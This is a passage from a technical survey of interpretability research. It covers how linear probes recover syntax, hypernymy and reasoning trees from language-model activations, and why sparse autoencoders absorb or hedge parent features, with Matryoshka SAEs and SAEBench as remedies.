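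Two properties predicted most of the variation in accuracy between relations. Accuracy was lower for relations whose words usually stand far apart and for relations whose heads vary widely in meaning. It fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. These results didn't carry over to a model trained on sentences with their words in random order, so the pattern depends on having learned from ordered text.

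These results may mean that the models represent long links less clearly, or that the probes learned to favor nearby words because so many links in their training data are short. Either way, an average score over ordinary text overstates how well the probe recovers the structure of long and deeply nested sentences, where word order is the least help in finding the tree.

### Category links between unseen words

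To test for category structure, a probe judges whether one word is a hypernym of another (a more general term, as "animal" is for "dog"). In an early test, Ravichander and colleagues (2020) trained a probe with one hidden layer on pairs of BERT activations and tested it on 576 pairs of words from WordNet. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's accuracy exceeded 90% when the training data had included the more specific word but not its hypernym. When both words were new, accuracy fell below 60%, close to chance, so the probe had evidently learned more about particular words than about the relation.

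Limisiewicz and Mareček obtained a more favourable result with their orthogonal probe, which used about 20 of BERT's dimensions to predict both a word's depth in WordNet and the distance between two words. However, they tested only pairs that occurred in the same sentence, and appearing together may itself be a clue that two words are related.

Cao, Yamada and colleagues designed their own experiment to close these loopholes. They excluded pairs from the same sentence and made sure that no test word had appeared in training, even in another grammatical form. They also trained an identical probe on random vectors and subtracted its score. Their probe scores a relation r between words w and v as

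e_wᵀ W_r e_v

where e_w and e_v are the two activations and W_r is a learned matrix. Swapping the words can change this score, so the probe can represent which word is the more general one. A distance can't do that.

They found that directional relations, which include hypernymy, were relatively easy to tell apart from others. The models' activations reflected the logical properties of those relations only moderately well. One such property is transitivity, which means that if a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, then a robin is an animal. The probe was trained on direct links alone and tested on indirect ones. In an earlier experiment by Lin and Ng, when a probe got both direct links right, it also got the indirect link right about 80% of the time, but its training data included indirect links. The newer evidence is better than the near-chance result of 2020, but it is stronger for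 single links than for a consistent hierarchy.

### H-Probes and trees in a reasoning task

Dawes and colleagues looked for a tree that a model needs to answer a question. They drew a binary tree with three or seven nodes in the prompt and labeled the nodes with random numbers. The model had to write out either the shortest path between two nodes or a route from one node through a second to a third. Each type made up half of the 1,000 tasks. The researchers tested three Qwen reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and three older Qwen chat models.

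They collected the activations at the node names in each final answer and reduced them to their ten leading principal components, which kept about 90% of the variance in most layers. They fitted the probes to half of the responses. The distance probe is a matrix with two to five rows. It matches length to the number of edges, whereas Hewitt and Manning's probe matches squared length. The depth probe is a single direction, and a node's projection onto it predicts the node's distance from the root. As a baseline, they shuffled the nodes of the true tree.

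The table gives the share of tasks each model answered correctly, the mean squared error of the distance probe with five rows, and the correlation between predicted and true depth. Both probe results come from held-out responses at the best layer.

| Model | Correct answers | Distance error | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
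| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

Probes recovered both distance and depth better for the real tree than for the shuffled one. In the largest reasoning model, a distance probe with two rows did almost as well as one with five, and probes trained on five separate parts of the data found similar subspaces. Depth was much harder to recover than distance. Its correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in depth, and that figure is optimistic because the best layer was chosen on the test data.

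Dawes and colleagues then applied the probes, without retraining, to trees of depth 3 and 4, some with missing branches. Distance transferred well, with high correlations in the middle and late layers, although the errors were larger. The correlation for depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3, but it had been weak on the small trees too. Dawes and colleagues suggest that a probe can infer distance from how nearby nodes are arranged, but needs a stable reference to the root to infer depth.

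A simpler explanation is that the distance probe reads the order of the nodes in the answer. Two nodes on a shortest path are as many edges apart in the tree as they are places apart in the written path. If the answer is "4 1 0 2", nodes 4 and 2 are three places apart and three edges apart. A probe that read only each node's place in the answer could therefore get every distance right in the tasks with a single destination, however deep the tree, and would beat the shuffled baseline. It would do worse when the model answered incorrectly, as the distance probe did, because consecutive nodes in a wrong path may not be neighbours in the tree.

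Routes that turn back could distinguish between the two explanations. When such a route mentions a node twice, the tree distance between the two mentions is 0, but they are at least two places apart in the route. Dawes and colleagues show several of these routes in which the probe's layout resembles the tree, but they chose these examples for their quality. The probe's score across all such routes would be stronger evidence.

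The researchers also tested less artificial tasks. GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems whose solutions do not come with trees, so the researchers used another language model to label which earlier steps each step depended on. They averaged the activations over each step. The best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth in the 14B reasoning model, and 0.26 and 0.52 in the 14B chat model. On two types of question from HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning, the reasoning model's correlations were 0.37 for distance and 0.91 for depth.

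Depth was easier to recover than distance on both of these benchmarks, the reverse of the result on binary trees. This counts against a general rule that models represent distance more robustly. Order may also matter in the mathematics problems. In a solution that is almost a single chain of steps, later steps are deeper, so a probe could estimate depth from position. Dawes and colleagues attribute the chat model's slightly better depth score to its shorter, more chain-like solutions.

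### From decoding to use

Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 for every animal and 0 otherwise, but every weight connecting it to later layers is zero. A probe would identify animals perfectly from this entry, even though changing it would never alter the output.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from which probes recover syntax more accurately are also better at grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammar with BLiMP, 67,000 sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. None of the probe scores predicted overall BLiMP performance. The structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant.

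Probe scores were significantly linked to the models' performance in only one of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words such as "himself". Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because a control probe trained only to predict similarities in word meaning also correlated strongly with one of the grammar tests. They also checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, in individual sentences from some of the hardest tests. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases. The models' overall grammar scores were close together, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Even so, a high probe score is a poor substitute for testing grammar directly.

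*Derivational Probing* (2025) reports a closer connection within a single model. Structural probes recovered links within short phrases in earlier layers of BERT and the main verb's links in later layers. The layer at which the main verb's links formed differed between sentences where BERT preferred the correct verb form and sentences where it didn't. However, BERT-base failed on only 16 of 1,000 examples, and the relationship between layer and verb preference is only a correlation.

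Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses what a probe reads, by deleting that information, as amnesic probing does. The effect has to be compared with that of a control deletion, because removing anything large enough will do damage. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the activations into latents, then ranked the latents by how closely their decoder vectors aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents.

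Removing 16 latents that aligned with the probe but had little influence on the answer changed 6% of answers. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both alignment and influence changed 13%, and removing random latents changed 1%. Part of the gap between 6% and 13% is expected, because the influence ranking already measured each latent's effect on the answer. When the researchers chose the latents using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 8.5% and 12.2% of answers changing. Alignment with the probe was therefore better than chance at finding latents that affect the answer, but it was not reliable.

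In the binary-tree task, Dawes and colleagues removed a six-dimensional subspace, with five dimensions for distance and one for depth, and tested the model only on tasks it had originally solved. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six leading principal components of the model's whole reasoning text. Removing the six leading components of the node activations, which requires no knowledge of the tree, reduced accuracy somewhat more.

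They also removed six random dimensions, but this is a weak comparison because the probes work inside the ten directions along which the node activations vary most, while a random subspace of an activation with thousands of entries contains almost none of that variation. Removing six random dimensions from within those ten directions would show more clearly whether the effect depends on the tree or only on how much was removed.

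On GSM8K, removing the distance subspace made the reasoning model lose 5.5% of its correct answers, compared with 2.7% for a random subspace. The model had 364 correct answers to begin with, so these losses amount to 20 and 10 answers. Removing depth and distance together did less harm than removing distance alone. The chat model lost far more, 33.8% compared with 6.2% for a random subspace. Dawes and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat model's computation is more fragile, not that it represents the hierarchy better.

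The result on HiBench was mixed. On questions that ask for the common ancestor of two nodes, the model originally got 33 of 82 right. Removing the probe's subspace made 16 of those 33 answers wrong, while removing a random subspace made 9 wrong. But removing the probe's subspace also corrected 16 answers that had been wrong, so the total stayed at 33. The removal clearly affected the answers, but it didn't lower the model's accuracy, which should have fallen if the subspace held a tree that the model needed.

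## Why standard sparse autoencoders lose the parent concept

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it might reveal a hierarchy that nobody has described. It can do this only if each parent concept has a latent that fires on every instance. Standard training discourages this because switching off the parent's latent whenever a child is present makes the code sparser without changing the reconstruction.

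### Absorption in the animal example

Suppose an SAE with three latents is trained on the animal example. In the desired code, the animal, dog and cat latents have decoder vectors v, r1 and r2. The animal latent fires on every animal, and the dog or cat latent also fires when the animal is a dog or cat. In a second code, the dog latent's decoder vector is v + r1 and the cat latent's is v + r2, so the animal latent is needed only when the kind of animal isn't stated.

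| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal of no stated kind | 15% | animal | animal |
| Dog | 6% | animal, dog | dog |
| Cat | 4% | animal, cat | cat |
| No animal | 75% | none | none |
| L0 | | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of activations | | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Both codes use three latents and reconstruct every activation perfectly. The encoder can easily compute the absorbed code. If the animal latent's encoder vector is v − r1 − r2, its dot product with the activation is 1 for a plain animal and 0 for a dog or a cat.

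The L1 penalty is proportional to the bottom row of the table, the average sum of activations. Decoder vectors must have length 1, so the dog latent's vector is (v + r1)/√2 and its activation is √2, or about 1.41. The average sum is then 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.41 ≈ 0.29, compared with 0.35 for the faithful code. For a dog, the faithful code's two activations are the lengths of the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the absorbed code's single activation is the length of the hypotenuse. No exact code can have a smaller sum, because activations on unit vectors cannot add up to less than the length of the vector they rebuild. Absorption also lowers the sum when the parent's component is weak, but by less.

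Training can also reach the absorbed code gradually. Let the dog latent write r1 + δv, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and let the animal latent supply the missing 1 − δ. The penalty for a dog is then proportional to

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a parent and one child. Their proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1, but as the formula shows, the conclusion also holds at fixed length.

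The absorbed animal latent fires on only 60% of animals. Everything it fires on is an animal, so a researcher looking at its strongest examples would label it "animal" and have no reason to suspect that it misses the other 40%. Its activation coverage of dogs and cats drops from 100% to 0%, so a search by coverage would miss both edges. The weights still contain traces of the hierarchy, since the dog latent's decoder vector includes v and the animal latent's encoder vector includes −r1. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between encoder and decoder could help researchers detect absorption, though it may have other causes.

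### Absorption in small trained models

The derivation shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will produce it. Chanin and colleagues tested this by training a four-latent SAE on their four artificial features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one feature so that it fired only when its parent did, the parent's latent did not fire when the child was active, and the child's decoder vector included the parent's direction. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

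Absorption is often partial when the data are less regular. In one variant, the parent's strength varied from input to input. A child latent with a fixed decoder vector can't match this variation, so the parent's latent still fired on the child's inputs as a correction. It fired at only 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, and not at all when the strength was 0.75. Some absorption also occurred when the child didn't always imply the parent. In a variant where the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone.

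SAEs that keep only the largest activations have no L1 penalty, but they limit the number of active latents. Chanin and colleagues trained one with an average limit of 2 per input on a set of 12 features. Inputs contained 2.14 features on average, so the faithful code would exceed the limit, but absorbing the parent lowers the average to 1.90. The SAE again learned the absorbed code. A limit of 3 would have removed the pressure to absorb in this toy model, but researchers can't choose a limit this way for a language model because nobody knows how many features are active in it at once.

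*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) reports the same failure with a larger tree of features in 20 dimensions. The standard SAE had as many latents as there were features, but its parent latents still stopped firing when a child feature was present.

### The first-letter task

Testing a language model for absorption requires a parent feature whose correct value is known for every input. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token, as in their "short" example. They gave Gemma-2-2B a prompt with some words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the tokens and used it as the reference on the remaining 20%.

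They compared the probes with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind trained on this model. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder vector was closest to the probe's direction. One or two latents usually stood out, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the chosen latents were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. Those from SAEs with a high L0 caught more words but also fired on more words that didn't start with the letter.

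Missed words alone don't prove absorption, since a latent's threshold could simply be too high. Tracing one case in detail gives stronger evidence. In an SAE at layer 3, a latent that otherwise tracked "starts with S" quite well didn't fire on "short". A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

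Switching this latent off greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector before switching the latent off, there was little effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" component inside the "short" latent. The parent's direction can be a small part of a latent's decoder vector. The cosine here is far below the 0.71 in the animal example because a real word latent also encodes everything else the model represents about the word.

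Chanin and colleagues turned this analysis into a metric. They first find the latents that together represent a letter, adding another latent only if it improves classification by a set margin. Next, they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. For each such word, they estimate how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer. A word counts as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and its cosine similarity with the probe exceeds 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

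The cosine threshold excludes few latents, because even random directions typically reach about 0.02, so the metric relies mainly on the test of causal effect. That test limits the metric to the first 18 layers, because after that the model has already moved the letter information to the position where it writes its answer. The metric probably underestimates absorption, because it misses words whose letter is spread over several latents and words on which the main latent still fires weakly.

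Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained for the study on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B, some with an L1 penalty and some with a fixed budget. The rate varied a great deal between letters and showed no clear trend across layers. It was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Both effects fit the derivation, because a wider SAE has room for more child latents that can take over the parent's direction, and stronger pressure for sparsity increases the benefit of silencing the parent.

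Width has the same effect on a more meaningful category. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on a small language model trained on simple children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

How often absorption affects ordinary categories is uncertain. The first-letter task may be unusually prone to it, because every word that starts with S is a specific token that could have its own latent. Many texts mention an animal without naming its kind. Training on these texts can lead an SAE to keep an "animal" latent, but that latent may still not fire on dogs.

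### Splitting and composition

Bussmann and colleagues distinguish feature splitting, which replaces the general concept completely, from absorption, which leaves a general latent with gaps. If the plain animals in the example were all horses or birds, and each kind had its own latent, the animal latent would have no inputs left to fire on. The SAE could then use that latent for something else, and the parent would remain only as a shared component of the children's decoder vectors.

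Splitting does less harm if the pieces are few and easy to find. In one layer-0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lowercase l. Using both latents gave clearly better classification than using either alone, and a researcher could recover "starts with L" by combining them. Absorbed words are harder to recover because they are scattered over many latents that each seem to represent something else.

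Composition involves features with no hierarchy between them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes that occur in every combination. Six latents are enough to represent them, with two active for each object. An SAE with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one latent is then active per object, and the L1 penalty for that object drops from 2 to 1.41.

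The saving comes from the same arithmetic as absorption, but composition can add false nodes to the hierarchy, whereas absorption hides real edges. A dog latent adds r1 to "animal", but a "blue square" latent contains nothing beyond "blue" and "square". If an SAE had latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", the last would look like a child of the other two in the firing patterns, although the network doesn't represent it as a separate concept. Composition is mainly a problem in wide SAEs because the number of latents it needs grows quickly with the number of values. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones.

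### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

Making the SAE narrower reduces absorption, but it causes a different failure. If an SAE has only one latent for the animal example, that latent should ideally represent v. Suppose it fires with strength 1 on every animal. The vector that minimises the squared error is then the average animal activation,

v + 0.24 r1 + 0.16 r2

because 24% of animals are dogs and 16% are cats. This mixture lowers the average error from 0.10 to about 0.08. The latent now represents "animal, and somewhat likely a dog or a cat", including when the animal is a horse. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. It comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the demand for sparsity.

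Their experiments with a single latent agree with this calculation. When the child was present in 20% of the parent's inputs, the latent's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent. Unlike absorption, the mixing affected the encoder and the decoder about equally. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help, since a child that occurs only with its parent doesn't make the latent fire on any additional inputs.

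Hedging also happens between correlated features that have no hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together, the latent for one picks up some of the other, though a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. If they tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the other, and the penalty has no effect. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both kinds of correlated features correctly. For a parent and child, however, a second latent leads to absorption, so the SAE doesn't recover them correctly with either one latent or two.

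Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the extra latents. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of the directions that the new latents now represent. They measured how far the old decoder vectors had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions. They used decoder vectors because absorption changes the parent's encoder vector but not its decoder vector.

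The experiment used SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero. Layer and L0 had much less effect. In one example, the new latent represented links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented "rel", an attribute that web pages use for style sheets and other kinds of link. This is the parent-child relation that the theory predicts.

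The random directions are a lenient baseline because decoder vectors concentrate in the parts of activation space where the data vary most. Even without hedging, changes to old latents would probably overlap more with new latents than with random directions. The sharp decline with width is therefore stronger evidence than the fact that no SAE reached zero. The mechanism predicts this decline, but adding 64 latents also changes an SAE with 128 latents much more than one with 65,536.

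### No single basic set of features

Even if small SAEs represent parent concepts imprecisely and large SAEs leave gaps in them, an intermediate size might avoid both problems. Leask and colleagues looked for a set of latents that was unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. They compared eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They also compared two Gemma Scope SAEs.

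Their first method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they sorted latents by whether their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE was above or below 0.7. In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents fell below this threshold. One of them, which fired on the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smaller SAE. Adding all the latents below the threshold reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10%.

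Most of the remaining latents represented information that the smaller SAE already captured, but more sparsely. Some closely resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a composed latent would. Two SAEs of the same size agreed much better, with 94% of their latents having a close match in the other. Which features an SAE learns therefore depends strongly on its width, and training another SAE of the same width would not reveal the problem.

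The second method tests whether latents can be broken down further by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four of its latents to reconstruct each vector. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also closely resembled the latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

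Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often compositions of simpler features. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. In the animal example, v makes up half of the squared length of the absorbed dog latent, and the other half is r1, which is specific to dogs. A small dictionary of shared components would capture v and miss r1. We would therefore expect the Einstein result if a child had absorbed several parents, and it doesn't show that GPT-2 has no separate direction for Einstein. On this reading, a meta-SAE might recover lost parents, and *A is for Absorption* mentions this as a promising direction.

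Leask and colleagues advise trying several SAE widths and keeping the one that works best for the task. This is harder when the goal is to recover a hierarchy, because its general and specific levels may be clearest at different widths. They tested two fairly small models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether a single basic set of features exists.

### When the parent alone is cheaper

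Sparsity can also favour the opposite outcome, where the parent keeps its latent and the children lose theirs. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when this happens. They call it "absorption", but *A is for Absorption* uses that word for the reverse, so "parent-only coding" is a clearer name. They acknowledge in an appendix that their theory doesn't predict the gaps in latents' firing that the earlier paper measured.

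In this model, a parent has K children, and each active child i adds the vector v + αrᵢ to the activation. The vectors v and all the rᵢ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and α sets how much the children differ from one another. The children activate independently, so several can be active at once. If k are active, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their rᵢ. The autoencoder's loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent.

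One latent per child gives a perfect reconstruction and costs λk. A single parent latent costs λ, but it leaves an error of α²k because it misses all the rᵢ. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when α²k + λ ≤ λk, or

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² when two children are active, and it falls towards α² as the number of active children, k, grows. When only one child is active, the threshold is infinite. Using the child's latent gives a loss of λ and using the parent's gives λ + α², so parent-only coding is always worse. Having one active child is the usual case in a taxonomy, where a word names a dog or a cat but not both. Sparsity alone can't explain why an SAE would represent dogs and cats only as animals, though having too few latents could.

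The faithful code differs from both of these and has one latent for v and one for each rᵢ. It also reconstructs perfectly but needs k + 1 active latents, so its sparsity penalty is always λ higher than that of the code with one latent per child. As in the animal example, when sparsity is the only consideration, using separate latents for the parent and for what distinguishes each child never gives the lowest penalty.

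Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula on 30 combinations of K and α, with 20,000 artificial activations for each. They computed the loss of both codes on every activation with at least two active children and found the λ at which the parent alone had the lower loss on half of them. This λ was within about 5% of the prediction in every case. The check used no trained SAE and recomputed the losses from which the formula is derived, so it mainly confirms that the most common value of k can be used in place of all the others. SAEs trained with a fixed budget were a better test, and they switched from one code to the other close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for what distinguished the children.

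They then tested the theory on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using a public set of SAEs trained on it. They took families of nouns from WordNet and estimated a threshold for each. The theory predicts that an SAE should be more likely to represent the parent concept in families with lower thresholds. They planned to feed the SAE one word at a time and record how often the same latent was the most active for the whole family. They preregistered a prediction that this share would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the threshold, but the correlation was +0.41. They attributed the wrong sign largely to family size, since one latent is more likely to be the most active for every word by chance when the family is small. The prediction also failed on the larger Pythia-410m.

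They replaced this measure with one that captures how much better the SAE's decoder vectors match the parent's direction than the children's. These directions are computed from the family's activations. They developed the measure on 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. With family size held constant, its correlation with the estimated threshold was −0.61 at layer 6 (75 new families) and −0.91 at layer 11 (41 new families). As a control, they replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of 500 such shuffles gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer.

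These results show a stable pattern that depends on real families, but they provide little evidence about the threshold. Each input contained a single word, so k was 1 and the true threshold was infinite. The researchers got a finite value by substituting family size for k. When family size is held constant, that value depends mostly on α, the amount by which the children differ. The correlation may therefore show only that a parent's direction matches the decoder vectors better when its children are more alike, which could happen without any trade-off between sparsity and error. The sibling control doesn't rule this out, because unrelated words have no common parent direction to match.

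Zhang and colleagues also added the family directions to Pythia's activations at layer 6. The parent's direction slightly raised the model's preference for the parent word, and random directions had almost no effect. But the children's direction raised it by the same amount, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses a separate direction for the parent.

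## Sparse autoencoders that favour general features first

The loss of a standard SAE measures only the final reconstruction, so it doesn't depend on which latent supplies the parent's direction. Two newer designs, Matryoshka SAEs and matching pursuit SAEs, can keep a parent's latent firing when a child is present. Matryoshka SAEs require a small subset of the latents to reconstruct each activation without the others, and matching pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time, starting with the best match. Neither design stores a tree showing which latents are parents of which.

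### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, arranges its latents in a fixed order. Bussmann and colleagues choose several prefix lengths, such as the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144 and so on up to the full set, and require every prefix to reconstruct the activation by itself. The loss is

L(h) = Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where the sum runs over the prefix lengths m, and ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. As in a standard SAE, sparsity comes from an L1 penalty or a limit on the number of active latents. The earliest latents contribute to every reconstruction and the last ones only to the longest, so training tends to put the features that reduce the error most at the front.

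Suppose an SAE for the animal example has three latents and two prefixes, the first latent alone and all three together. In the faithful code, the first latent adds v for every animal. Alone, it misses r1 for dogs and r2 for cats, so its expected error is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. In the absorbed code, the first latent doesn't fire on dogs or cats, so it misses all of v + r1 or v + r2. These vectors have squared length 2, so the expected error is 0.20. All three latents together reconstruct perfectly in both codes, so the absorbed code's total error is 0.10 higher. Its sparsity penalty is still lower, but when λ is small the difference in penalty is much less than 0.10, so the absorbed code has the higher loss.

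The prefixes penalise absorption only if a boundary separates the parent from the child. If "animal" and "dog" are both in the shortest prefix, every prefix contains both, so none of them penalises the absorption. Drawing new prefix lengths at random for each training batch would eventually put a boundary between any two latents. Bussmann and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2B and found it no better than fixed lengths on their metrics.

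A latent's position also depends on how common and how strong its feature is. A frequent specific feature can reduce the error more than a rare general one, so it can come earlier in the order.

### The side effect on short prefixes

A short prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, so it shows hedging, meaning that its latents mix in parts of features that have no latent in the prefix. In the animal example, the best direction for a single latent is v + 0.28r1 + 0.17r2, scaled to length 1, which tilts from v towards dogs and cats. Using this direction instead of v lowers the error of the one-latent prefix from 0.10 to about 0.076.

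The full reconstruction limits this tilt because, when the animal's kind isn't stated, a tilted latent adds some of r1 and r2 that shouldn't be there, and no other latent is active to correct it. The table compares four choices for the first latent, assuming that the dog and cat latents fire only on their own kind and correct the first latent's errors on those inputs.

| First latent | Error of first latent alone | Error of all three latents | Sum |
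|---|---|---|---|
| v, silent on dogs and cats | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| v, fires on every animal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| v + 0.28r1 + 0.17r2 | 0.076 | 0.015 | 0.091 |
| v + 0.17r1 + 0.11r2 | 0.080 | 0.006 | 0.086 |

The last row has the lowest possible sum, so the equally weighted loss is lower for a slightly wrong parent than for the correct one. The error also affects the children, because the dog latent has to remove the bit of r2 that the animal latent wrongly added, and the cat latent has to remove the bit of r1. As a result, the dog and cat latents have a cosine similarity of about −0.33, although r1 and r2 are perpendicular.

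### Tests of Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on the artificial tree of 20 features where a standard SAE had absorbed the parents. They drew ten prefix lengths for each batch, mostly short ones, and always included the full SAE. The parent latents now fired whether or not a child was present, and each decoder vector closely matched one true feature, with only small components of others. The researchers gave the SAE exactly as many latents as there were features and adjusted its penalty to match the true average number of active features, but nobody knows either number for a language model.

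Results were similar for the children's-story model. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for female words that still fired on "Lily" and "Sue", even though it also had separate latents for each name.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, and the Matryoshka version had five prefixes. The baseline was a standard BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs around a fixed average. The table gives the results with an average of 40 active latents.

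| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Bussmann and colleagues expected the slightly worse reconstruction, since the prefixes stop the SAE from using absorption to save latents. When they fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, its predictions worsened about equally with both designs, at least when more latents were active. Training with prefixes took about 50% longer.

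They also trained meta-SAEs (SAEs fitted to another SAE's decoder vectors) on smaller versions of both designs. The meta-SAEs explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder vectors and 55% in the BatchTopK ones. The Matryoshka latents therefore overlapped less with one another, as expected if fewer child latents include their parent's direction.

The first-letter task suits this design. "Starts with S" is a very common feature, so its latent is likely to be in an early prefix, while latents for single words come much later. The low absorption rate may not carry over to a rarer parent, because its latent could fall between the same two prefix boundaries as its children's latents.

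Using more prefixes reduced absorption but worsened reconstruction. With three prefixes instead of five, the SAE preserved Gemma's predictions better but showed more absorption. With ten instead of five, it showed slightly less absorption, but its reconstructions harmed Gemma's predictions much more and its latents were harder to interpret.

The design showed no clear advantage on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers can check the latents against the known state of the board. It did about as well as other SAEs when few latents were active and somewhat worse when more than 150 were. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 is a large number for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 entries. These games are also a weak test of whether the design recovers parent features, because reconstructing a board mostly requires knowing what piece is on each square,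 which involves little nesting.

### Results on SAEBench

*SAEBench* compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Its absorption metric measures how much of the first-letter direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. Unlike the original metric, it works at every layer and detects partial absorption. With *SAEBench*'s settings, the metric counts any latent that contributes positively to the direction, however small its cosine with that direction, so it includes small contributions from unrelated latents.

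Three other tests measure how well an SAE separates concepts:

- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers delete the latents most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart in balanced data.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** deletes the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks that only the probe for that class becomes less accurate.
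- **RAVEL** changes one fact about an entity and checks that others stay the same. For example, it tries to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

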